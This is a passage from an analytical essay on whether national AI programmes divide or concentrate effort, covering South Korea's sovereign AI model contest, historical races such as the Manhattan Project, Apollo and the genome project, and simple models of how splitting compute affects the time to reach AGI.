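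In the best-known estimate, from 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of this computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The researchers had identified only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese clusters are easy to miss, so the true gap between the countries may be smaller. Still, China released slightly more frontier models than the United States that year, with perhaps a fifth as much computing power.

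Nearly all of this money passes through the same few suppliers. Nvidia dominates AI chips, and Akimitsu points to the three firms that make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the packaging that joins memory and processor. If every country starts a national project at once, they will all be waiting for the same suppliers.

### South Korea's contest

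South Korea has tried to benefit first from having several projects and later from concentrating resources on fewer. In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to build a national AI model, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The contest began with five teams (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). At each stage the ministry evaluates the teams' models, eliminates some teams and gives the rest more chips.

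The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud, an early favourite, had adapted foreign models although the rules required teams to train their own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. The ministry had planned to keep four teams, so it opened an extra round to fill the gap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply. One industry insider said many companies saw limited returns for the risk.

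A start-up called Motif Technologies took the empty place but lost it in August. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives scores of 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry itself said Motif's model was the best from any country other than the United States and China.

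However, benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and the ministry said that Motif had done less well on practical usefulness. Motif filed an objection. One difficulty with concentrating resources by official decision is that the judges must first agree on what they want. A ministry that wanted the most capable system would probably have kept Motif, while one that wanted a model for Korean industry could reasonably have preferred LG or SK Telecom.

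Each of the three remaining teams receives computing power worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. By October 2026 they had entered the third stage. The ministry now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 instead of late 2026, as originally planned.

Meanwhile the government has decided that the contest is not enough. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials acknowledge AI has changed too fast for their original target, particularly since Claude Mythos appeared. A separate programme to build a frontier model is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion is for training data,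 according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Participating companies must match the state's money.

One lead developer will run the new programme. The government will choose it by tender, and single firms, groups of firms and specially created companies can all apply, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which cites Reuters in *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*. Korea could therefore have two finalists in the old contest alongside a better-funded project. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that this makes sense, because companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model if it succeeded, and suggests that concentrating resources on it could be more effective.

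The 4.7 trillion won that South Korea's government plans to invest in domestic frontier AI is to come through a new Future Response Fund (이데일리, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, 2026). The opposition tried to abolish the fund, but it survived and is part of the 2027 budget that the National Assembly passed on 2 December (HeadTopics, *2027년 예산안 본회의 통과, 여야 합의로 총액 825조 원 확정*, 2026). The science ministry's share of that budget includes 9.4 trillion won for AI (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026).

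These sums are large for Korea but small by the standards of the race. Amazon plans to spend $3.5 billion about every six days in 2026. Even if private investors double the state's money, the frontier programme will have less than 1% of what the five American companies plan to spend in one year. It may still produce a good model, since followers can spend much less than leaders, but it will barely change how the world's computing power is divided.

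### Other national programmes

India and the European Union have mostly paid for computing power that several developers can use. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. After R1 appeared, the government invited proposals for Indian models, chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 and later added other teams. In February 2025, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in investment, including €20 billion for very large data centres that companies and researchers would share. Japan's industry ministry has subsidised computing for a changing group of developers since 2024.

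Programmes like these make it cheaper for many teams to enter, so they tend to divide a country's work. They can also leave every team too small to compete with the leaders. A government that wants its own project at the leading edge has to choose a winner at some point, as Korea is now trying to do.

### Rivalry or profit?

Developers who entered the field after a surge in attention did not necessarily do so because of rivalry between countries. ChatGPT showed investors that people would pay for an AI product, and a founder in Paris or Beijing could have started a company for that reason alone. The cost of training a model of a given quality was also falling, which would have brought in some developers even without a surge.

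The timing of an announcement can also mislead. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A deal that large takes more than a day to arrange, so they must have begun planning it before the release. India's mission also predates R1, by ten months.

State programmes are better evidence of rivalry, since officials give their reasons. One Korean official told The Korea Herald that the contest was a push to ensure the country "can stand on its own in the global AI race". The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, justified the frontier programme partly by citing the threat of cyberattacks. But he also wants the contest to expand the use of AI in industry, which would make sense even for a country without rivals. Companies must match the state's investment in the frontier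 programme, so it can go ahead only if some of them also expect to gain from it.

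## What happened in earlier international technology races?

Governments paid for most of the work in earlier technology races, so rivalry between countries is easier to see in them than in the recent surges of interest in AI. In the races for the atomic bomb, the Moon, a new generation of computers and the human genome, news of a rival brought in a lot of money, even when the news was wrong. Who controlled the money mainly determined whether it went to one project or several.

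### The atomic bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and scientists soon wrote to their governments about its military uses. Hiebert (2023) recounts that one letter reached the German army's head of weapons research in April 1939. That October, President Roosevelt learned of a letter from Albert Einstein, who believed the German government was supporting uranium research and urged the US government to do the same.

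Roosevelt's government began its atomic research cautiously, and Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, puts its first spending at $6,000, in February 1940. The effort grew quickly only after July 1941, when a British committee code-named MAUD reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years.

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and chemical methods cannot separate it from the rest. The Americans had to sort atoms by a tiny difference in weight or make a different material, plutonium, in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 their scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods would work first, so they recommended pursuing all four. The Navy kept working on a fifth.

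| Method | Decision in late 1942 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Build a medium-sized plant | It broke down repeatedly, and the Army enlarged it several times |
| Gaseous diffusion | Build at full scale | Engineers struggled for years to make a key part, the barrier |
| Plutonium from reactors | Build at full scale | It supplied the Nagasaki bomb |
| Centrifuge | Cancel | It played no further part in the wartime project |
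| Liquid thermal diffusion | Leave to the Navy | The Army adopted it in 1944 |

According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt approved the proposal to build the atomic bomb on 28 December 1942. The programme eventually cost more than $2 billion, four times the sum itemised in the proposal.

Relying on a single method of enriching uranium would have been risky. The MAUD committee wanted to use gaseous diffusion alone, but by 1944 the British had given up on it. The American committee considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method until one member, James Conant, talked it out of the idea. That method also fell short of expectations. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, eventually combined several processes, feeding partly enriched uranium from one plant into another. He could do this fairly easily because he commanded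 all the plants.

The centrally run bomb project, though, passed over a method that a small outside project kept developing. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, so the physicist Philip Abelson developed thermal diffusion separately, as part of the Navy's research on power for submarines. Gosling writes that Groves was not up to date on this work until J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the bomb laboratory, wrote to him in April 1944. Abelson's plant had 100 separating columns. Groves ordered one with 2,142 and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running.

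Britain's work took longer to join America's. Roosevelt had suggested a joint effort in 1941, but London, which was then ahead, hesitated. By the time it wanted to join, the Americans had overtaken it and were restricting what they shared. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine the work on 19 August 1943. They reasoned that it might go faster if they pooled "all available British and American brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials. In return for the American spending, Churchill let the US president set the terms for any commercial benefits after the war.

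The merger ended soon after the war. Congress stopped most of the sharing in 1946. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The two countries had avoided duplicating work while they fought a common enemy, but Britain repeated much of it afterwards.

Germany never brought its work together in this way. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) describes three groups that ran separate reactor experiments without central leadership and competed for uranium and heavy water, a liquid that helps sustain a nuclear reaction. In the last large experiment, in early 1945, Werner Heisenberg's team used 664 uranium cubes and failed to start a self-sustaining reaction, while another group had about 400 more cubes. Poor personal relations probably made cooperation harder. Hiebert notes that scientists at the Berlin institute looked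 down on Kurt Diebner, the Army physicist placed in charge of it.

Pooling might therefore have given Germany a working reactor, but a bomb was much further off. Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores* compares a "large-scale" German experiment, planned for 3 tons of uranium, with reactors at Oak Ridge and Hanford that held about 106 and 255 tons. Even if pooling had tripled the German amount, it would have been less than a tenth of Oak Ridge's. Germany also chose to spend its resources elsewhere. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes a German research director who thought the demands of the work were justified only if it was certain to bring some benefit soon. Dividing the work slowed it, but that was probably not the main reason Germany had no bomb.

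The Allies did not know how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

### The Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States already had competing programmes in its armed services. In 1955 an expert committee had chosen the Navy's satellite project, Vanguard, over a proposal from Wernher von Braun's team at the Army. After Sputnik, the Pentagon told the Army to prepare a launch as well. Vanguard's rocket exploded on the launch pad in December. The Army put the first American satellite into orbit 84 days after getting its order. The committee had chosen the slower team,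 but the United States recovered quickly because the Army's team still existed.

President Eisenhower and Congress put civilian space work under one agency, NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency. It took over the Vanguard satellite project at once and von Braun's rocket team in 1960. The merger was incomplete because the Air Force kept its own military space programme.

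In May 1961, weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA's annual spending rose from about $400 million in 1960 to nearly $6 billion in 1966, more than 4% of the federal budget. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) puts the total cost of the Apollo Moon programme at about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, more than ten times that of the Manhattan Project.

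NASA's engineers compared options on paper for reaching the Moon, whereas Groves had built several full-scale solutions to his main problem. In 1962 NASA chose a plan in which a small lander would separate from a ship in lunar orbit. Companies competed for contracts, but usually only one built each major part. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

Although the Soviet state owned every project on its territory, its Moon effort was more divided than the American one. Design bureaus, state engineering organisations under powerful chief designers, competed for the leadership's favour. In August 1964 the leadership gave Sergei Korolev's bureau the job of landing on the Moon and Vladimir Chelomei's the job of flying a crew around it. Chelomei also proposed his own landing craft, with a different giant rocket.

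Korolev had already fallen out with the leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuels to use. Glushko would not build the engines for Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, so Korolev turned to a bureau that specialised in aircraft engines. It could supply only fairly small engines, so the N1's first stage needed thirty. All four test launches failed, the first in February 1969 and the last in November 1972. The leadership stopped the programme in 1974 and formally cancelled it in 1976.

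Division was only one of the Soviet programme's troubles. Soviet leaders approved a Moon landing more than three years after Kennedy did. Korolev died in January 1966, and his engineers never tested the N1's whole first stage on the ground. The programme was also short of money. Estimates usually put spending on the N1 and its lunar craft at about 3.6 billion roubles by 1973, which is hard to convert into dollars but was well below what NASA spent on Apollo. A single Soviet project with the same money and start date might have lost too.

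Some of the divided work also proved useful. In 1965 the leadership cancelled Chelomei's spacecraft and assigned the flight around the Moon to a Korolev craft launched by Chelomei's Proton rocket. No crew made the trip, but the Proton launched satellites and space stations for more than half a century.

In September 1963, Kennedy suggested a joint American and Soviet expedition to the moon. It never happened, and the two countries kept funding separate programmes.

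### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest precedent for a surge of alarm about AI. The trade ministry presented its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and started work in 1982. It wanted to build computers that reasoned by logic and ran many processors at once. Japanese firms had already taken over markets for cars and electronics, and foreign governments feared they would do the same with computers.

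| Programme | Run by | Years | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese trade ministry, with computer firms | 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Experimental computers and logic languages, but no commercial success |
| MCC | A consortium of American companies | 1983–2000 | Roughly $50–75 million a year in the mid-1980s | Research and spin-off companies, but no lasting lead for its members |
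| Strategic Computing Initiative | US Department of Defense | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Parallel computers and military software, but no general machine intelligence |
| Alvey | British government, with industry | 1984–1990 | £350 million | Closer ties between universities and firms, but few successful products |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Community, with industry | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units | Many cross-border research teams, but little change in the market |

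At 1984 exchange rates, the Strategic Computing Initiative, Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT together cost about $2.6 billion, more than six times what Japan spent on its project. Alarm over the project therefore led to far more spending than the project did, but it does not explain all of the $2.6 billion. ESPRIT and Alvey also paid for work on chips and office systems, and European officials had begun discussing joint research with industry before the Tokyo conference.

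Japan invited Britain to join its programme, and a British delegation went to Tokyo in 1981. But talks between the British manufacturer ICL and the Japanese firm Fujitsu suggested that the two sides could cooperate only in narrow areas. Britain then started a rival programme, Alvey.

The same alarm led companies in the United States to pool some of their research. MCC's members paid for shared research and sold competing products based on it, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk of such arrangements. At the same time, the Pentagon ran a separate programme whose aims included driverless vehicles and an electronic assistant for pilots. The country therefore responded with two large programmes, one of which combined part of the work of rival companies.

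Few of these programmes were single projects. ESPRIT and Alvey in particular divided their money among many universities and companies. This increased the number of people working on AI but did not create a rival comparable in size to the Japanese centre, let alone to a company like IBM.

The disappointing results are hard to blame on this division. The Fifth Generation project was fairly concentrated, with a central institute and a clear technical plan, and it failed too. Ordinary computers improved so fast that specialised machines lost their advantage, and writing down knowledge as logical rules proved much harder than expected. The five programmes would probably have met the same obstacles if they had worked as one.

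Separate programmes at least tried different things. The Pentagon funded self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University, and in the late 1980s a small neural network learned to steer one of them. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, later became the basis of modern AI. A single worldwide programme based on the Japanese plan might not have funded neural networks. But nobody in the 1980s ran separate programmes in order to test them, and most of the money went to other approaches.

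### The human genome

The race to read the human genome set a private company against a public project that already spanned several countries. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to finish in 2005 at a cost of about $3 billion. At least twenty institutions took part, mainly in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China. By early 1998 they had read less than a tenth of the genome.

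In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory instruments, later renamed PE Corporation, announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome. Venter promised to finish in three years for $200–300 million. He planned to break the whole genome into random fragments, read them by machine and have computers put them in order. The public project was using a slower method that first worked out where large pieces belonged in the genome.

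Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for Britain's share, nearly doubled its funding. That autumn the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000 and concentrated most of the work in five large centres. An outside rival had divided the field in two and led the public side to concentrate its own work.

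Venter and the leaders of the public project announced their drafts of the human genome together at the White House on 26 June 2000. The public project declared its work complete in April 2003, a little under five years after Celera's launch. Under its original timetable, it would have finished more than seven years after the launch.

Celera deserves only part of the credit for the difference. Reading DNA was getting cheaper anyway, largely because of new machines. Celera's parent company made the most important of these and sold them to the public centres as well. The public project also saved time by producing a draft with many gaps before a finished sequence. Even the 2003 version covered only about 92% of the genome.

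The two sides also shared knowledge unequally. The public centres put their data online within a day, and Celera combined it with its own but restricted how others could use Celera's data. Scientists still argue about how well the company would have done without the public data. In late 1999 the two sides discussed working together, but the talks broke down over access to data.

Of the four cases, the race between Celera and the public genome project best supports the view that a second project speeds up the first. But Celera had its own funding, so the race does not show what would have happened if the public project had given half its budget to a competitor.

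### How far do the comparisons hold?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names the Manhattan Project and Apollo as the two main historical analogies for a US national AI project. Both succeeded, which makes a single project look more promising than it would if the list included Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Both also had a single customer, the US government. In 1943, no investor could legally fund a private atomic bomb, and the president could order the Navy to stay out of the work.

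AI companies, by contrast, sell their systems long before anyone reaches AGI. They can therefore continue without government money, and a country can get a second project without deciding to have one. In 2026 alone, the five American companies with the largest spending plans could spend more than three times the total cost of Apollo, so a government today could not easily outspend private industry as Washington did during the war.

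Celera is a closer match in this respect, because it planned to earn money by selling access to its data. This was difficult while the public project was giving away a similar product, and within a few years Celera had turned to developing drugs. Companies that sell access to AI models face a comparable problem when rivals release open ones, although so far their revenue has grown much faster than Celera's did.

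Most of these races also had a clear finish line. Scientists knew whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had reached the Moon, and governments could cut spending afterwards. NASA's budget was already falling when Apollo 11 landed. The Fifth Generation project had no such test of success. Its aims were probably the most like those of today's AI developers, who do not agree on what would count as AGI.

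Countries rarely merged their efforts in these races. Britain joined the Manhattan Project when it was fighting for survival and could not afford to build its own plants, and it started its own bomb program after the war, once the Americans had stopped sharing. The countries in the genome project cooperated for longer, but they were not trying to gain a military advantage over one another. Neither situation looks much like relations between the United States and China today.

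Four cases are also too few to estimate how often a surge multiplies projects. If a surge did so only half the time, four races chosen at random would still all show it one time in sixteen. These four are famous races, which people remember partly because there were rivals, so they are not a random sample. A list like this is much less likely to include a government that abandoned a programme early, or never began one because a neighbour was too far ahead.

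## Does dividing the same resources slow the work down?

Celera brought its own money to the genome race, so the field gained funding as well as a second project. To see what division does on its own, suppose the world's AI chips, researchers and money stay the same and only the number of projects changes. Speed can mean how soon the leading project reaches a milestone such as AGI, or how fast the whole field gains knowledge that everyone in it can use. Division usually delays the leader, but it may still speed up the field if the projects try different things and publish what they find.

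### What a smaller share of the chips costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Along the way, the AI's help makes research ten times as productive. At any given level of capability, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so a project needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

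Compute in the model doubles every six months, and the pace at a given capability therefore doubles every twelve. Over T months, a project that starts with research compute C accumulates research in proportion to √C × (2^(T/12) − 1). Every project needs the same total to finish. So if a project with compute C₀ takes T₀ months, a project with compute C takes T months, where

*2^(T/12) = 1 + √(C₀ ÷ C) × (2^(T₀/12) − 1)*

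Gan's main scenario has three equal labs that each take 18 months. Each lab added to the model brings its own compute, so Gan does not study pooling, but the formula can be applied to it. The last bracket, 2^(T/12) − 1, is about 1.83 when T is 18 months. A merged project would have three times the compute of one lab, which divides the bracket by √3, giving about 1.06. Then 2^(T/12) is about 2.06 and T is about 12.5 months, roughly five and a half months less than for one lab alone.

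If a pooled project that would need 18 months is split into thirds, the same steps multiply 1.83 by √3 for each third, which gives 3.17. Then 2^(T/12) is 4.17, and T is about 24.7 months. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of the pooled compute | Months to finish |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 |
| 60% | 21.0 |
| 50% | 22.1 |
| 33% | 24.7 |
| 20% | 28.2 |
| 10% | 33.1 |

A project with a tenth of the compute takes less than twice as long, partly because its speed falls only with the square root of its compute. Compute also keeps growing, so a slower project does its later work with more chips. If compute didn't grow, cutting a project's chips to a third would lengthen it from 18 months to 31.

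These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that the pace of work rises with the square root of compute. If the pace rose in direct proportion to compute, a project with a third of the chips would take 26.8 months, and if it rose only with the fourth root, 22.2 months. The delay also depends on the length of the takeoff. Splitting a 9-month project three ways adds four and a half months, and splitting a 36-month project three ways adds about eight and a half.

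The formula also leaves out much of what makes division good or bad. It assumes that each lab keeps its findings to itself, that management uses no resources, and that every lab is certain to succeed eventually. In one variant, all the labs publish everything at once, but Gan counts the average of their research rather than the sum, so the variant includes the change in incentives but not the time that sharing would save.

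### Parallel attempts

Nobody knows which approach to AGI will work, or whether any of the current ones will. The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Early estimates of a method's cost and promise are often badly wrong, and the first stages of development are usually cheap compared with the later ones. It can therefore be worth trying several methods, learning from them and dropping the worse ones before the expensive stage.

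Suppose three projects each try a different method, and each method has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%. If all three projects use the same method, that chance is only 30%, because they succeed or fail together.

Real projects probably lie in between. Suppose the three methods all rest on one assumption, such as that language models can lead to AGI, and that this assumption has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each method has a 60% chance of working, but if it is false, none of them works. Each method still has a 30% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%.

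Dividing a fixed budget may also make each attempt less likely to succeed, but each attempt's chance can fall a lot before the overall chance of success does. If a single attempt would have a 30% chance, three independent attempts with a chance of about 11% each are just as likely to produce at least one success.

A single AI project could try several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did under one general, Leslie Groves. It would have the same 66% chance as three rivals, and once a method worked it could move everybody onto it, while rivals would first have to find out about the success and copy it. The case for separate projects is that a single project gets the full benefit of parallel attempts only if its leaders keep funding methods they do not believe in, which they may not be willing to do. Groves had lost track of thermal diffusion, and it survived because the Navy paid for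 it.

### Do rival developers copy each other?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study when competing developers end up with similar models. In their theory, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding to maximize its wins in head-to-head comparisons with rivals, minus the cost of the investment. Developers can differ in how well they turn investment into each capability.

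Developers that are good at the same things tend to make the same choices, so their models are similar. Developers with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two capabilities, each developer is four times as productive as its rival at a different one, and invests only in that one.

Two models that look alike on a leaderboard may still come from independent research. In another example, two developers invest in entirely different inputs, yet their models have almost identical profiles. This happens because the ranking gives nearly two-thirds of the weight to one capability, and each developer finds its own way to improve it.

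The paper's data come from LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For each 10 points that a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points in that category. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best narrowed by 53%, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth-best by 66%.

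The models still differed in their strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 showed a strength or weakness that lasted through every quarter. Overall specialisation rose at first and later declined.

So developers have been catching up where they were weak while remaining somewhat distinct. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the rankings caused this, and votes on answers are weak evidence of how anyone trained a model. A developer that closed a gap may have copied its rival or solved the problem by itself. The evidence counts against every project duplicating the others, but it can't show that their chances of reaching AGI are close to independent.

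### Duplication, secrecy and management

Separate projects waste effort when they each solve the same problem, which slows both the leader and the field. But one large project duplicates work too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this effect. When researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

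This loss slows each project, but the field as a whole may still progress faster. Under Gan's square-root relationship, a project with a third of the compute works at about 58% of the pooled project's pace, at the same level of capability. If three such projects made entirely different discoveries, together they would make 1.73 times as many as the pooled project. If they all made the same discoveries, the field would progress at 58% of the pooled pace. If each discovery is either unique to one project or common to all three, and the projects share their discoveries, the field gains from division when more than about 37% of each project's discoveries are unique.

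That calculation assumes the square root describes crowding within a project. If returns diminish because the whole field is running out of good ideas, three projects run out of them just as one would, and the total stays below 1.73.

Rival projects duplicate some spending because each has to train its own model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. Suppose the field has 90 units of compute, and a full-size training run uses 10. A single project can train its model and run eight full-size experiments. Three projects with 30 units each can train a model and run two experiments each. The field then runs six experiments instead of eight, but each project can learn from only two unless its rivals publish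 their results.

Dividing the resources slows the work more when rivals keep their research secret and less when it spills over between them. Suppose a project with a third of the pooled compute can use a quarter of its rivals' research as if it were its own. Its effective share rises to half, and the time it needs falls from 24.7 months to 22.1. If it can use half of their research, it needs 20.3 months, and if it can use all of it, 18. Spillover is usually late and incomplete, so the real saving would be smaller.

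A merger removes secrecy between the merged teams but can increase it towards everyone else. A single project that stopped publishing would probably reach its milestone sooner than any of those teams would have alone, while universities and other countries learned less than before and the field's shared knowledge grew more slowly.

Management problems offset some of the speed gained by merging projects. A larger organisation needs more meetings, approvals and layers of command, and its leaders can shut down a good idea everywhere at once. In Gan's model, a merged project would have to waste two-thirds of its compute to lose its advantage over three separate projects. If it wasted half, it would take 22.1 months, compared with 24.7 months for each of the three. It could even stop all research for more than fourteen months at the start and still catch up, because it would keep accumulating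 chips during the pause.

That last result reflects the model's assumptions more than it does real mergers, because the model has no staff who could resign, forget what they were doing or join a rival. If researchers are as scarce as chips, a long reorganisation could do lasting damage.

### Do larger firms innovate faster?

Economists have argued for decades about whether large firms or competitive markets produce more innovation. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues for large firms. Kenneth Arrow argued in the 1960s that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because a new product would replace one that already earns it money. Joseph Schumpeter had earlier described innovation as the way firms reshape markets, and on that view counting the firms in a market today is a poor way to judge it.

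Jamison relies mainly on studies of mergers. In hard drives and cloud computing, mergers often coincided with more research spending or better results. Some studies across industries found that research fell as a share of sales after mergers, but largely because sales rose. Studies of drug companies gave mixed results, and the apparent decline in research disappeared once economists accounted for why the firms merged.

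Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that concentration leads to stagnation. His main example is Western Union, which bought up its rivals in the American telegraph business. In the 1880s it charged 38 cents for ten words, when twenty words cost 25 cents in England, and critics accused it of neglecting its network. He also argues that the costs of regulation protect large drug companies from newcomers.

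Both are opinion pieces, and neither settles what would happen with AI. Firms that choose to merge expect to work well together, so they are weak evidence about firms that a government pushes together. Most of the firms that chose to merge also still had competitors afterwards. Western Union's prices show that a monopoly can treat customers badly, but they don't measure how fast it invented things. The drug example is largely about regulation.

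Arrow's argument also concerns how much a firm chooses to spend on research. The comparison here holds that amount fixed, but a merged AI project might change it. In Gan's scenario, each of the three labs puts 50% of its compute into research. If they merged and put only a sixth of their combined compute into research, they would have the same research compute as a single lab had before, and the work would again take 18 months. Competition discourages such a cut, and Gan finds that rivalry makes labs go much faster than they would under a common rule.

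Frazier suggests a compromise modelled on Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers. Companies would jointly study basic problems, such as efficient training methods, and keep competing on products. That would reduce duplication without giving one leadership control over every approach. But it works only for problems that companies don't see as a source of advantage, and there may be few of those in a close race.

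### When AI does much of the research

Researchers are harder to pool than chips, because they can leave. As AI takes over more of their work, a merged project has less to lose from departures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts labour at about 70% of research and development spending in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training leading AI models. They also explain that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how strongly research responds to that input.

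Suppose three equal projects merge, and enough people leave that the merged project has three times the chips of one original project but no more staff. If each input's weight equals its share of spending, the research effort is as follows.

| Weight of human staff in research | Effort of the merged project, compared with one original project |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 times |
| 33% | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times |

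If everyone had stayed, the effort would have tripled. Pooling chips therefore becomes more valuable as research depends less on people, provided that more chips can make up for missing staff.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if the inputs replace each other easily and near 0 if each is useless without the other. They got 2.58 with a model that measured compute by its total amount, and about zero with one that measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models.

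If the first result is right, a project in a divided field can make up for having few chips with more or better AI researchers, who design smaller and cleverer experiments. If the second is right, a project with a third of the chips can run a third as many large experiments, and extra intelligence helps it very little.

The data are too limited to show which of them is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 which suggests that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would do no harm if it were the same every year, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed over time.

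Other evidence suggests that AI is already competing with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share may still be small, since it could have started near zero. Ideas may also be getting less scarce. Anthropic compared its models' choices about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model chose better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

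Dividing resources may slow the work more than Gan's formula implies. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. A smaller project may therefore gain less from the same discovery, even if it learns of it immediately.

Division might also decide whether AI research can keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent figure is at most about 9%, though rising. Such an acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In that model, whether it occurs depends on how quickly AI improves and how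 quickly ideas get harder to find, not on the amount of compute. A project with a third of the chips would therefore move more slowly than a pooled project, but its progress would accelerate if the pooled project's did. However, the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a small project might still stall where a large one would not.

Pooling chips also has a drawback when most of the researchers are AI systems. A merged project might use its extra chips to run more copies of its best model, and those copies would probably share the same blind spots. Three projects with different models might explore more approaches, as three groups of people would. The LM Arena rankings show that companies' models have different strengths, but they don't show whether the models would propose different experiments.

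## Do rivals push each other to go faster and take more risk?

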